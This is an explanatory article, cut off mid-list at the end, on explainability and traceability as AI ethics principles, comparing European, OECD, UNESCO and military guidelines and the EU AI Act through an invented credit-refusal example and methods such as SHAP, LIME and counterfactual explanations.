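# Explainability and Traceability as AI Ethics Principles and Their Relation to Legal Transparency Duties

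## Background: AI systems, the parties involved and an example credit decision

Explainability and traceability are two principles in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system is explainable to the extent that a given audience can understand why it produced an output. It is traceable if someone can use records to reconstruct how its makers built it and what it did in use. Guidelines and laws usually treat both as part of transparency, which also includes notices to users and the publication of information about models.

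According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators around the world have mostly produced non-binding ethics guidelines and recommendations on AI, while the European Union (EU) opted for binding rules. Those rules, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Their heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems for credit scoring and recruitment.

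### An invented credit refusal

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A woman applies to a bank for a consumer loan. The bank puts her details through a scoring formula that it bought from a software company:

Score = 20 + income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address

The bank approves applications that score at least 50. The applicant's file shows an income of 38,000 euros, two missed payments and three years at her address. Her score is 20 + 38 − 20 + 6 = 44, so the bank refuses the loan.

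The formula is simpler than most real ones, but not unrealistically so. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, it uses twelve criteria, while the old score used about 250 data points. Each criterion earns points, which are added together, and SCHUFA says the total lies between 100 and 999. SCHUFA also promises that consumers will be able to calculate their score themselves without any training in statistics.

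### Model and system, building and use

The scoring formula is a model. The software company took records of past loans, some repaid and some not, and ran a training procedure that adjusted the numbers in the formula until high scores went mostly to people who had repaid. Those numbers, such as the 20 and the −10, are the model's parameters. The formula only calculates a score, so other software has to fetch the missed payments from the bank's files, compare the score with 50 and send the letter. The model and everything around it make up the system.

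Lawmakers and engineers have drawn the line between AI models and AI systems badly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions were vague about where a model ends. For today's AI, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the structure that combines them, called the architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that holds the parts together. By these definitions, a chatbot's model does not include the text a user types, the standing instructions a company places in front of that text, or a database in which the chatbot looks things up. The European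 Commission, the EU's executive body, reasons similarly about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. It considers that an agent will typically count as a system because it contains a model and usually has some form of interface.

In the credit example, the cut-off of 50 is part of the system, not the model, so the bank can change it without changing the model's formula. An explanation of a refusal that covers only the model may therefore omit the deciding factor, and may also attribute the decision to the wrong company. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components around the model had led it to produce the obscene text.

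A second distinction is between building a system and using it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide a system's life into these two phases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many regulators have borrowed, lists more phases in its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from planning and data collection through testing to operation and retirement. It cautions that the phases often repeat and need not come in order.

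Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, while the finished system uses input data to produce an output. The applicant's three figures are input data, and the training data are records of other people's past loans, which she has probably never heard of. Once a system is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed until somebody installs a new version. Some systems keep learning, however, and the European Commission points out that such a system may then give a different result for the same input. Anyone who looks into a refusal months later therefore needs to know which version of the model was in use at the time.

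### The four parties and what they would want to know

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six categories of actor in the Act, including importers and distributors. The two that matter most in disputes like this one are the provider and the deployer, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that article of the Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. Here the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had written the formula itself for its own use, it would be both.

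The woman who applied for the loan is the affected person, a term that Article 3 uses in its definition of AI literacy but does not define. The fourth party is the supervising authority. Under the AI Act, this is a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on the EU market meet the rules. Data protection authorities can also intervene. Sun and colleagues recount that the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model.

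After the refusal, these four would ask different things. The applicant would want to know what counted against her, whether the bank has her facts right, and whether she could do anything to be approved next time. Details of the training procedure would be of little use to her. The bank, which must answer to her for a formula it did not make, would want to know whether its staff used the system according to the provider's instructions and whether the figures they entered were correct.

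The software company worries most about a flaw in the formula, which would affect every bank that bought it, whereas a wrong entry at one bank is that bank's problem. The company knows the model well but may never have seen the applicant's file. The authority will care less about the 44 than about whether both companies met their duties, in her case and everyone else's, and it needs evidence that does not depend on either company's word. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls this auditability, defined as the capacity of a system to undergo independent evaluation against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs.

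Real arrangements are often more complicated. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of a credit agency that runs a scoring system and passes the scores to others, who then decide on a loan or a mortgage. In this example, the agency is the deployer, and the lender is a third party that only receives the score. An applicant who is refused therefore has to deal with two organisations, the lender that refused her and the agency that calculated her score.

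### Two questions about one score

Why did the model give 44? The formula and three inputs settle that, and a patient person can check it with a pencil.

How the model and its data came to be as they are is a separate question, and the formula does not contain the answer. Some person or procedure set the value of a missed payment at ten points rather than five. The old loans behind that figure came from a particular place and period, and perhaps from customers quite unlike this one. Somebody tested the formula and approved it for sale. The entry "two missed payments" in her file also came from some source, and it may or may not be correct.

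Complaints about the new SCHUFA score show how these questions differ in practice. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose ratings had dropped although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. Some had gone from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient". One consumer, writing a week after the launch, called the drop neither transparent nor justified. SCHUFA has opened the new score's formula to consumers, so the score itself is about as easy to explain as credit scores get. But the complainants were puzzled by the change from their old score. The most likely cause is that SCHUFA replaced one model with another, which consumers cannot discover by adding up the new score's twelve sets of points.

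The pencil method also has narrow limits, because most AI models now in use are far too large for anyone to read an answer off them. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations, dominate the high-impact uses of AI, according to Sun and colleagues. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "ten points off for a missed payment". Verma and colleagues list this opacity among the main technical obstacles to auditing AI.

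Credit scoring is a partial exception. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that lenders still widely use logistic regression. This method computes a weighted sum, much like the invented formula, and converts it into a probability. But lenders have a reason to switch, because other methods can be more accurate. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.734 and a neural network 0.792.

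Alcarva's readable model was not fair either. Although it used no sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, the favourable-outcome rate for a marginalised group was only 0.67 times the rate for the comparison group. With the neural network, the ratio was 0.58. Calculating the readable model's ratio required a test on the lender's applications, because the weights alone were not enough.

### Principles, standards and duties

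A demand such as "keep records of what the system did" can be an ethics principle, a technical standard or a legal duty. The wording may be nearly the same in all three, but they differ in who has to comply and in the consequences of not complying.

Ethics principles are voluntary, and those who adopt them are bound only by conscience and concern for their reputation. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission recommended in its guidelines that AI systems and their decisions be explained in a way suited to the people concerned. A bank that ignored this advice might attract bad press or lose a customer, but it could not be fined for doing so.

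A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out in detail how to do or describe something. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, defines terms used in AI. Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a contract or law requires it. EU law gives extra weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance by other means.

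Legal duties bind everyone the law names, and an authority can enforce them. Fines under the AI Act depend on the infringement and can reach 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, according to *Are you Ready for the AI Act?*, the law firm VdA's edition of the text.

The Commission's guidelines on the Act fit none of these descriptions well. They give an official reading of a binding law, yet the European Commission states that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. Their status matters for the credit example because it is unclear whether so simple a formula, with weights learned from data, is an "AI system" in the legal sense. If a loan officer had made up the weights, it would not be one, because the Act's definition excludes systems that rest solely on rules written by people. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression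 in a passage on excluded systems. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replies in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the passage concerns only systems for improving mathematical optimisation, and that logistic regression used for other purposes falls within the law. The Commission's own departments disagreed on the point, and Bertuzzi reports that their dispute delayed the guidelines in February 2025.

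The European Commission's later draft on high-risk systems describes a case close to the invented one. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number meant to support a consumer credit decision. The draft does not settle whether a short weighted sum is an AI system, but the invented case assumes that it is. If the Court were to decide otherwise, the AI Act would still apply to banks that use neural networks but not to those with the most readable formulas, which would remain subject to data protection law.

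## How ethics guidelines define explainability and traceability

The main international guidelines on AI ethics appeared between 2018 and 2021, and all include explainability, traceability or both. They use the same words but define them differently. The US Defense Department uses "traceable" for something close to what other bodies call explainable, and NATO combines the two into one principle.

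### Explicability and the European guidelines

In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues published an ethical framework for AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI. They compared 47 AI principles from six existing sets and found that most fitted under four headings familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility and accountability. A system is intelligible if people can answer the question "How does it work?" and accountable if they can answer "Who is responsible for the way it works?"

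Explicability supports the framework's other principles. People need some understanding of what a system is doing to judge whether it does good or harm, and some idea of why a bad outcome happened to hold the system's makers to account.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent High-Level Expert Group, keep explicability as one of four ethical principles and turn the principles into seven requirements for AI systems. Floridi and colleagues had used explicability to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for it. The guidelines place the first under transparency and the second under accountability, which they tie to fairness rather than explicability.

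The guidelines divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a page from an EU-funded project on data protection in research, reproduces the definitions. For traceability, developers should document the datasets and processes behind a decision "to the best possible standard", including how they gathered and labelled the data and which algorithms they used. They should also record the system's decisions. The group's reason is that when a decision turns out to be wrong, the record helps someone find out why and prevent a repeat.

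Explainability covers "both the technical processes of an AI system and the related human decisions". Technical explainability means that people should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. Where a system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a timely explanation suited to the person asking, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The group also wanted explanations of how far a system shapes an organisation's decisions, why it is designed as it is, and why the organisation uses it.

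This would give the woman refused a loan much more than the calculation behind her score of 44. On a generous reading, she could ask why the bank relies on a score, whether a loan officer ever overrules it, and why the cutoff is 50. It is less clear whether she could also ask why a missed payment lowers her score by ten points. That looks like a design choice, but the software company made it, and the definition does not specify which company should answer her.

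The group accepted that explainability has limits. An organisation might have to trade it against accuracy, and it is not always possible to say why a model produced a particular output. For such "black box" systems, the group suggested other measures, including traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. Traceability is therefore both something every system should have under the guidelines and a partial substitute where explanation fails. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be.

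The December 2018 draft of the guidelines received more than 500 comments. From June to December 2019, the European Commission had organisations test a list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. The expert group presented the final list in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The checklist is more concrete than the definitions; for example, one question is whether an organisation can trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a given decision.

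### The OECD and UNESCO

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) pairs explainability with transparency in principle 1.3 and puts traceability under accountability in principle 1.5.

Under Principle 1.3, "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, should give plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic that led to an output, so that the people affected can understand it. This applies only "where feasible and useful". A separate item says that they should give information that lets people challenge an output that has harmed them. All information given under the principle should suit the context and the state of the art.

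The 2019 version also had both items, but it placed the plain information on factors and logic under the item on challenging an outcome and did not include the words "where feasible and useful". Digital Policy Alert, a service that follows digital regulation, counts this as one of three provisions that moved in 2024. The change leaves someone in the applicant's position slightly worse off in one respect, because the revised text no longer specifies what information a challenge requires. However, the 2024 version adds the sources of the data, which she would want to know if the two missed payments in her file were a mistake.

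The OECD's explanatory note *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* states that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. These may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome, and they may be trade secrets.

Under the OECD's principle 1.5, AI actors should ensure traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle". Traceability should make it possible to analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries, as far as the context and the state of the art allow. In 2024 the OECD moved this passage from the principle on robustness, security and safety to the one on accountability, which it considered the most appropriate place.

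The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. According to the American Society of International Law, the Recommendation addresses "all actors in the AI system life cycle" and calls on them to increase transparency and explainability.

UNESCO's definition of explainability is the most technical of the group. It requires making intelligible a system's outcome, its input and output, and how each algorithmic building block works and contributes to the result. Anyone could do this for the loan formula, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for a large neural network. UNESCO's members softened the requirement by adding that outcomes and the steps towards them should "aim to be" understandable and traceable, as appropriate to the context.

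The Recommendation is firmer about explanations for people affected by decisions. Users should receive a meaningful explanation with any decision whose effect on them is not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low in risk. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make their case to a member of staff who can review and correct it. Traceability appears mainly under responsibility and accountability. Under the Recommendation, technical and institutional designs should make the working of AI systems auditable and traceable, particularly to address conflicts with human rights.

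Neither text is legally binding. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, with the expectation that governments will do their best.

### Two military principles

Neither of the two military texts provides for explaining a decision to the people it affects. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable in both combat and non-combat uses. The department's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* defines "traceable" to mean that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". Transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documentation are the records meant to give them that understanding.

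The Defense Innovation Board's October 2019 proposal, *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, names "technical experts" as the people who need to understand the technology. The Department of Defense changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include a commander or an operator with no engineering background. The change makes the principle harder to satisfy, because documents that are clear to an engineer may mean nothing to the person who has to act on the output.

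*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recommends logging and monitoring development, testing, operation, audits and user behaviour. It also recommends that systems support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it. Unlike the civilian guidelines, it warns that an adversary with access to the audit trail might work out how an algorithm operates and attack it.

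One of the six principles in NATO's 2021 AI strategy is titled "Explainability and Traceability". It requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures, with verification, assessment and validation by NATO or its member states. The principle's short text does not use "explain" or "trace" outside the title, and it does not specify who should be able to understand the applications.

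NATO's principle appears to be modelled on the American one. NATO states that it drew on its members' approaches, and both texts list methods, sources and procedures in the same order. NATO's text omits the words "auditable", "documentation" and "relevant personnel", which indicate in the American text what to record and for whom.

Both principles remain in effect in 2026, though the American one is in a weaker position. NATO's revised 2024 strategy repeats all six principles and calls for AI to be adopted in accordance with them. NATO also set up a review board to help put them into practice (NATO, 2022).

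The American announcement now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection" and may be outdated. The notice refers to the collection as a whole, so it is weak evidence that this particular announcement is outdated. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, provides better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026. The report describes the department's current approach, Responsible AI, as implementing the ethical principles, and notes that the department's January 2026 strategy seeks to put speed first.

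Adopting a principle also does not ensure that it is followed. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the five principles are not enough to guide implementation and that standard language and definitions are a foundational task. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials say that weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. According to GAO, the department reported 378 uses of AI that month.

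### The definitions compared

| Text | What to explain or record | For whom | At what stage | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission expert group, 2019: explainability | Technical processes and related human decisions | Anyone concerned, at their level of expertise | On demand, where the impact on people's lives is significant | Possible trade-off with accuracy; depends on context and stakes |
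| European Commission expert group, 2019: traceability | Datasets, data gathering and labelling, algorithms, the system's decisions | Not stated | Building and use | "Best possible standard" |
| OECD, revised 2024: explainability | Data sources, factors, processes or logic behind an output | People affected | Once there is an output | "Where feasible and useful"; context; state of the art |
| OECD, revised 2024: traceability | Datasets, processes and decisions | Whoever inquires | Whole life cycle | Context; state of the art |
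| UNESCO, 2021: explainability | Outcome, input, output and each algorithmic building block | People affected and users | Whole life cycle, and with each decision of lasting effect | Appropriate to context and impact |
| UNESCO, 2021: traceability | The working of the system | Not stated | Whole life cycle | Particular attention to human rights and the environment |
| Department of Defense, 2020: "traceable" | Technology, development processes, operational methods, data sources, design documents | Relevant personnel | Development and deployment | "Appropriate" understanding |
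| NATO, 2021: joint principle | Understandable and transparent applications, with review methods, sources and procedures | Not stated | Whole life cycle | "Appropriately" |

### Whether an explanation includes human choices

The bank's cut-off of 50 is a good test of these definitions because someone at the bank chose it, rather than the model calculating it.

The European expert group counts such choices as part of explainability, but it says only that explanations of design choices and of the reasons for using a system "should be available", without specifying to whom. Under the OECD's principle, the applicant could probably learn that the cut-off exists, since it belongs to the logic that led to the refusal. The questions of who set it, and why at 50 rather than 40, fit more naturally under traceability, which covers "decisions made during the AI system lifecycle". Those records serve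 "inquiry", which may or may not include questions from a refused customer. The building blocks in UNESCO's definition of explainability are pieces of computation, so the definition does not cover the reasons behind the number, although the separate entitlement to reasons for a decision might cover some of them. The American principle covers development processes, but only for the department's own people.

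The narrow view has some merit, because anyone with access to a model can check an explanation of its calculation by running it again. An account of why a manager chose a cut-off of 50 is harder to check, because it depends on the records kept, and people are not always reliable about their own reasons. The list of relevant choices also has no natural end. The cut-off depends on how much risk the bank accepts, which depends in turn on a board decision about profits.

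The applicant would have received her loan if the cut-off had been 40, but an explanation confined to the model would omit this. A guideline that limits explanations to the computation therefore needs a traceability principle that covers human choices, such as the cut-off, and lets the affected person see at least some of the records. The OECD's text covers these choices but leaves open whether the affected person can see any records.

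### Understanding or blame

The European guidelines place traceability under transparency. The OECD placed it under robustness in the first version of its principles and moved it to accountability in the second, in 2024. Each body's choice reflects what it thought traceability records were for. The European group wanted to learn why a decision went wrong and to avoid the next mistake, while the OECD now wants somebody to be able to answer questions. The US Defense Department wants its personnel to understand what they are using, and it treats responsibility as a separate principle.

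Other texts link traceability to accountability. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for the Council of Europe, places it beside answerability, which concerns who is accountable for an outcome, and auditability, which concerns how to hold designers and implementers to account. Traceability there means documenting every stage of the data's life, including the parties involved and what they did. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) uses the word more broadly. Users must be able to understand both a result and how the system reached it, and it must be possible to find out who is responsible for a wrong decision. The term has a more neutral meaning in software engineering. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international standard that defines it as the degree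 to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements and tests.

The difference affects what goes into the file. Suppose that one of the applicant's two missed payments never happened. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know which database the entry came from and which version of the software fetched it, but has little need for names. Someone assigning responsibility needs to know who made the entry, who should have checked it, and whether anyone had complained about that database before. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says that accountability requires not only good records but also identifiable actors, some way of questioning them, and the possibility of consequences. A technical log without names would provide none of these additional elements, even if its technical details were complete.

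The two aims may also conflict, and none of the definitions addresses this. Staff who expect investigators to use a record against them have a reason to write less in it, and a less detailed record is less useful for finding faults too.

### Kroll's account of traceability

Traceability has many meanings, which raises the question of what the principle would require of an actual system. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world express the idea, derives a set of software requirements from them, and surveys the technologies available to meet those requirements.

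On his account, one must establish not only how a system worked but also how people created it and what they meant it to do, in enough detail to account for its behaviour. This requires a development record, which shows how the system was created, and an event log, which shows what it did in use. Both must be connected to the goals of those who govern the system. People must also be able to understand the system's mechanical operation and the human decisions behind it, so records that are accurate but unreadable are not sufficient.

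In the loan case, the event log would show that the system took in 38, 2 and 3, calculated 44 and compared it with 50. The development record would show which old loans the software company used, how the training procedure arrived at ten points for a missed payment, and who approved the formula for sale. Without a stated purpose, these records would show what happened but provide no standard for judging it. If the company had built the formula to vet customers for mobile phone contracts and the bank had used it for consumer loans, the refusal would be hard to defend even if both records were complete and correct.

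Kroll goes furthest beyond the guidelines' definitions of traceability in his treatment of purpose, which the guidelines cover under other headings. The European expert group put the reasons for deploying a system under explainability, while the Department of Defense and NATO ask for "explicit, well-defined" uses under reliability. Kroll also treats accountability as the goal, with traceability showing how, when and why transparency can serve it, whereas the European group treats traceability as a way of achieving transparency. On Kroll's view, disclosure that doesn't help anyone hold others to account would have little value.

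One drawback of this account is its breadth. If traceability includes an understanding of why a system behaves as it does, it already covers much of explainability, and it becomes harder to notice when an organisation has kept good records but still cannot explain an output. Kroll also identifies gaps between what traceability requires and the tools that practitioners have.

### Recital 27 of the AI Act

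EU lawmakers put the expert group's wording in the preamble to the AI Act. Recital 27, one of the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, recalls the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven headings. The expert group had called these requirements, but the recital describes them as "non-binding ethical principles".

The recital describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", but defines neither term. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should learn what it can and cannot do, and affected persons should learn about their rights. The three parts from 2019 are still recognisable, and the mention of rights is new, but most of the detail is gone. The recital replaces the "best possible standard" of documentation with "appropriate" traceability, and it does not mention human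 decisions or fitting an explanation to its audience.

Recital 27 does not create a duty either. It states that it leaves the Act's binding requirements unchanged. Under the recital, the principles should be applied "when possible" in the design and use of AI models and should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. It also encourages companies, researchers and standards bodies to take them into account in voluntary standards and good practice. The Court of Justice of the EU has long held that the preamble of an EU law has no binding force of its own. A judge may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to add an obligation that the articles lack. If the bank gave the applicant no explanation, she could cite recital 27 to support her reading of an article, but her claim would have to rest on the article itself or on a provision of data protection law.

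## How a model's decision is explained, and how reliable the explanation is

Guidelines that ask for explanations mostly let engineers choose the method, and there are four main ones. Engineers can build a model simple enough for people to follow, estimate how much each input contributed to an output (feature attribution), or look for a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome (counterfactual explanation). A language model can also write out its reasoning.

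Feature attribution and counterfactuals are the usual tools for explaining credit models that are too large to read. Most versions feed inputs into a finished model and record the outputs, so a bank can use them on a model it bought even if it has never seen the formula.

### A model simple enough to read

The invented credit formula needs no such tool. Given the sum 20 + 38 − 20 + 6 = 44, the applicant could work out that three more years at her address would have raised her total to 50.

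However, the sum does not rank the reasons for the refusal. Only the missed payments subtract points, so only they seem to count against her. Her income adds 38 points, which makes it look like a strength, but an income of 5,000 euros would also add points. Whether her income counts as low depends on what someone chooses to compare it with.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution begins with choosing whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank compares her with its average applicant, an imaginary person who earns 42,000 euros, has 0.5 missed payments, has spent five years at the same address and scores 67. The bank could just as well compare her with a borderline group, whose members on average earn 36,000 euros, have one missed payment, have spent six years at their address and score 58.

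| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Share of the difference | Borderline group | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 38 | 42 | −4 | 36 | +2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −15 | 1 | −10 |
| Years at address | 3 | 5 | −4 | 6 | −6 |
| Score | 44 | 67 | −23 | 58 | −14 |

The applicant's income counts against her when she is compared with the average applicant, who earns more, and for her when she is compared with the borderline group, who earn less. Both explanations are correct, but a letter with only one of them would give her a one-sided idea of her finances. A bank that picks the comparison group after the decision can choose which idea she gets.

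Dividing the difference is easy here because the formula treats each input separately, which most machine-learning models do not. If the software company added a rule that takes 20 points off anyone who earns less than 40,000 euros and has spent less than four years at their address, the applicant would score 24, while the average applicant would still score 67. The penalty applies only when both conditions are met, so it is unclear how to divide the 20 points between the low income and the recent move.

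The usual answer comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley's formula to models and treats the inputs as players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, which is the average effect of switching that input from its reference value to the applicant's value, taken over all orders of switching the n inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The second bracket is the effect of switching input i after the inputs in S have switched. The first bracket is the fraction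 of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Three inputs can be switched in six orders. In three of them, income is switched before years at address, and switching it costs 4 points. In the other three, the applicant's short stay at her address is already in place, so switching income also triggers the penalty and costs 24. The average for income is −14. Years at address gets −14 in the same way, and missed payments stays at −15. The three shares add up to −43, the change from 67 to 24. Shapley's formula splits the penalty evenly between income and years at address, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the bank's rule implies that the two contribute equally to it.

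The calculation needs the model's output for every combination of switched inputs, which means 8 outputs for three inputs, 4,096 for twelve, and more than 10⁷⁵ for 250. Some kinds of model, such as decision trees, allow shortcuts, but for others software has to estimate the shares from a sample. Some combinations also describe people who cannot exist. If a model used age as well, the calculation might need a score for a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years at the same address.

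LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is the main alternative to Shapley values. It generates many fictional applicants who resemble the real one, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, measure LIME's local faithfulness as the average squared gap between the sum and the model's output. The original credit formula is itself a weighted sum, so the gap would be zero and LIME would return the formula's own weights of 1 point per thousand euros, −10 per missed payment and 2 per year. These differ from the Shapley shares of −4, −15 and −4 because they measure the effect of a small change from the applicant's present position, while the Shapley shares measure her distance from a reference.

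With a more complicated model, the sum only approximates what the model does and depends on which applicants the software happens to invent. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes a related weakness of after-the-fact explanations in general: two nearly identical people can receive the same prediction but very different explanations.

### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation gives a set of inputs, close to the real ones, that would have led to a different decision. The applicant scored six points below the 50 needed for approval. She would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, which would have raised her score to 54, or with an income of 44,000 euros, which would have raised it to exactly 50. An income of 40,000 euros combined with five years at her address would also have been enough.

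Someone has to decide how the software weighs a missed payment against 6,000 euros, and that decision determines which of these is closest. Which options the software should show also depends on its purpose. Software that gives advice should leave out the missed payment, since she cannot undo a payment she really missed, but software that helps her check her file should put it first.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) examines whether the people affected can use explanations to answer practical questions, such as whether earning more would be enough to get a loan. The counterfactual answers that question directly, but the attributions do not. A share of −4 for income might lead the applicant to expect that an average income would be enough, but the average of 42,000 euros would bring her only to 48. A share of +2 suggests that income is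 not her problem, although another 6,000 euros would have been enough.

The counterfactual also holds only if nothing else changes. If she moves to another city for a job that pays 44,000 euros, her years at address fall to zero and her score is 44 again.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) acknowledges that counterfactuals take little computation and are easier to understand than other explanations, but finds them an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. In the applicant's case, suppose the letter stated only that an income of 44,000 euros would have been enough. It would not mention the two recorded missed payments, so she would have no reason to suspect an error if one of those entries were false.

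### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Engineers choosing a method can consult the ranking in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026). The paper scores ten explainable AI (XAI) methods on seven properties, from 1 (the method lacks the property) to 5 (it has the property fully). The methods include SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals at once.

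| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that influenced the output | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves out no input that influenced it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Covers the model's full rationale | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Stable under small changes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Detailed | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are expert judgements rather than results from running the methods on a common set of models. ChatGPT 4o proposed initial scores, and the three researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. They stress that a method's score has meaning only relative to the scores of the other nine.

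Sovrano and colleagues then weighted the properties by what they think each part of the AI Act requires. For article 86, which covers explanations to affected persons, SHAP ranks first with a score of 0.80 out of 1. The published ranking lists only the top three methods, but the same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, tied with the third-place method, and 0.40 for LIME. SHAP also ranks first for the duties to inform deployers and enable human oversight (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). LIME and DiCE do not qualify for technical documentation because they explain single decisions, while the documentation must describe the whole model.

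The order of the methods did not change when the team shifted the legal weights by up to 0.2, which suggests that the ranking is not sensitive to small changes in those weights. However, the team did not vary the property scores, which are less firmly grounded than the weights. A method that lacks a property altogether also still gets a 1, which counts as 0.2 in the final score.

Sovrano and colleagues give SHAP its two 5s for exact Shapley values and note that approximations such as KernelSHAP can be less faithful. Even exact values depend on which reference is chosen. Both attributions for the applicant are exact, so both would get the 5s, yet they differ on whether her income helped her. LIME and DiCE have low stability scores. If the bank ran DiCE twice on the same refusal, for example, the applicant might get two different pieces of advice.

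### Disagreement over what counts as faithful

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed, sounds like something one could simply measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They compare three:

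- **Sufficiency** tests how much of the output remains when the model sees only the inputs that the explanation names.
- **Comprehensiveness** tests how much of the output disappears when those inputs are removed.
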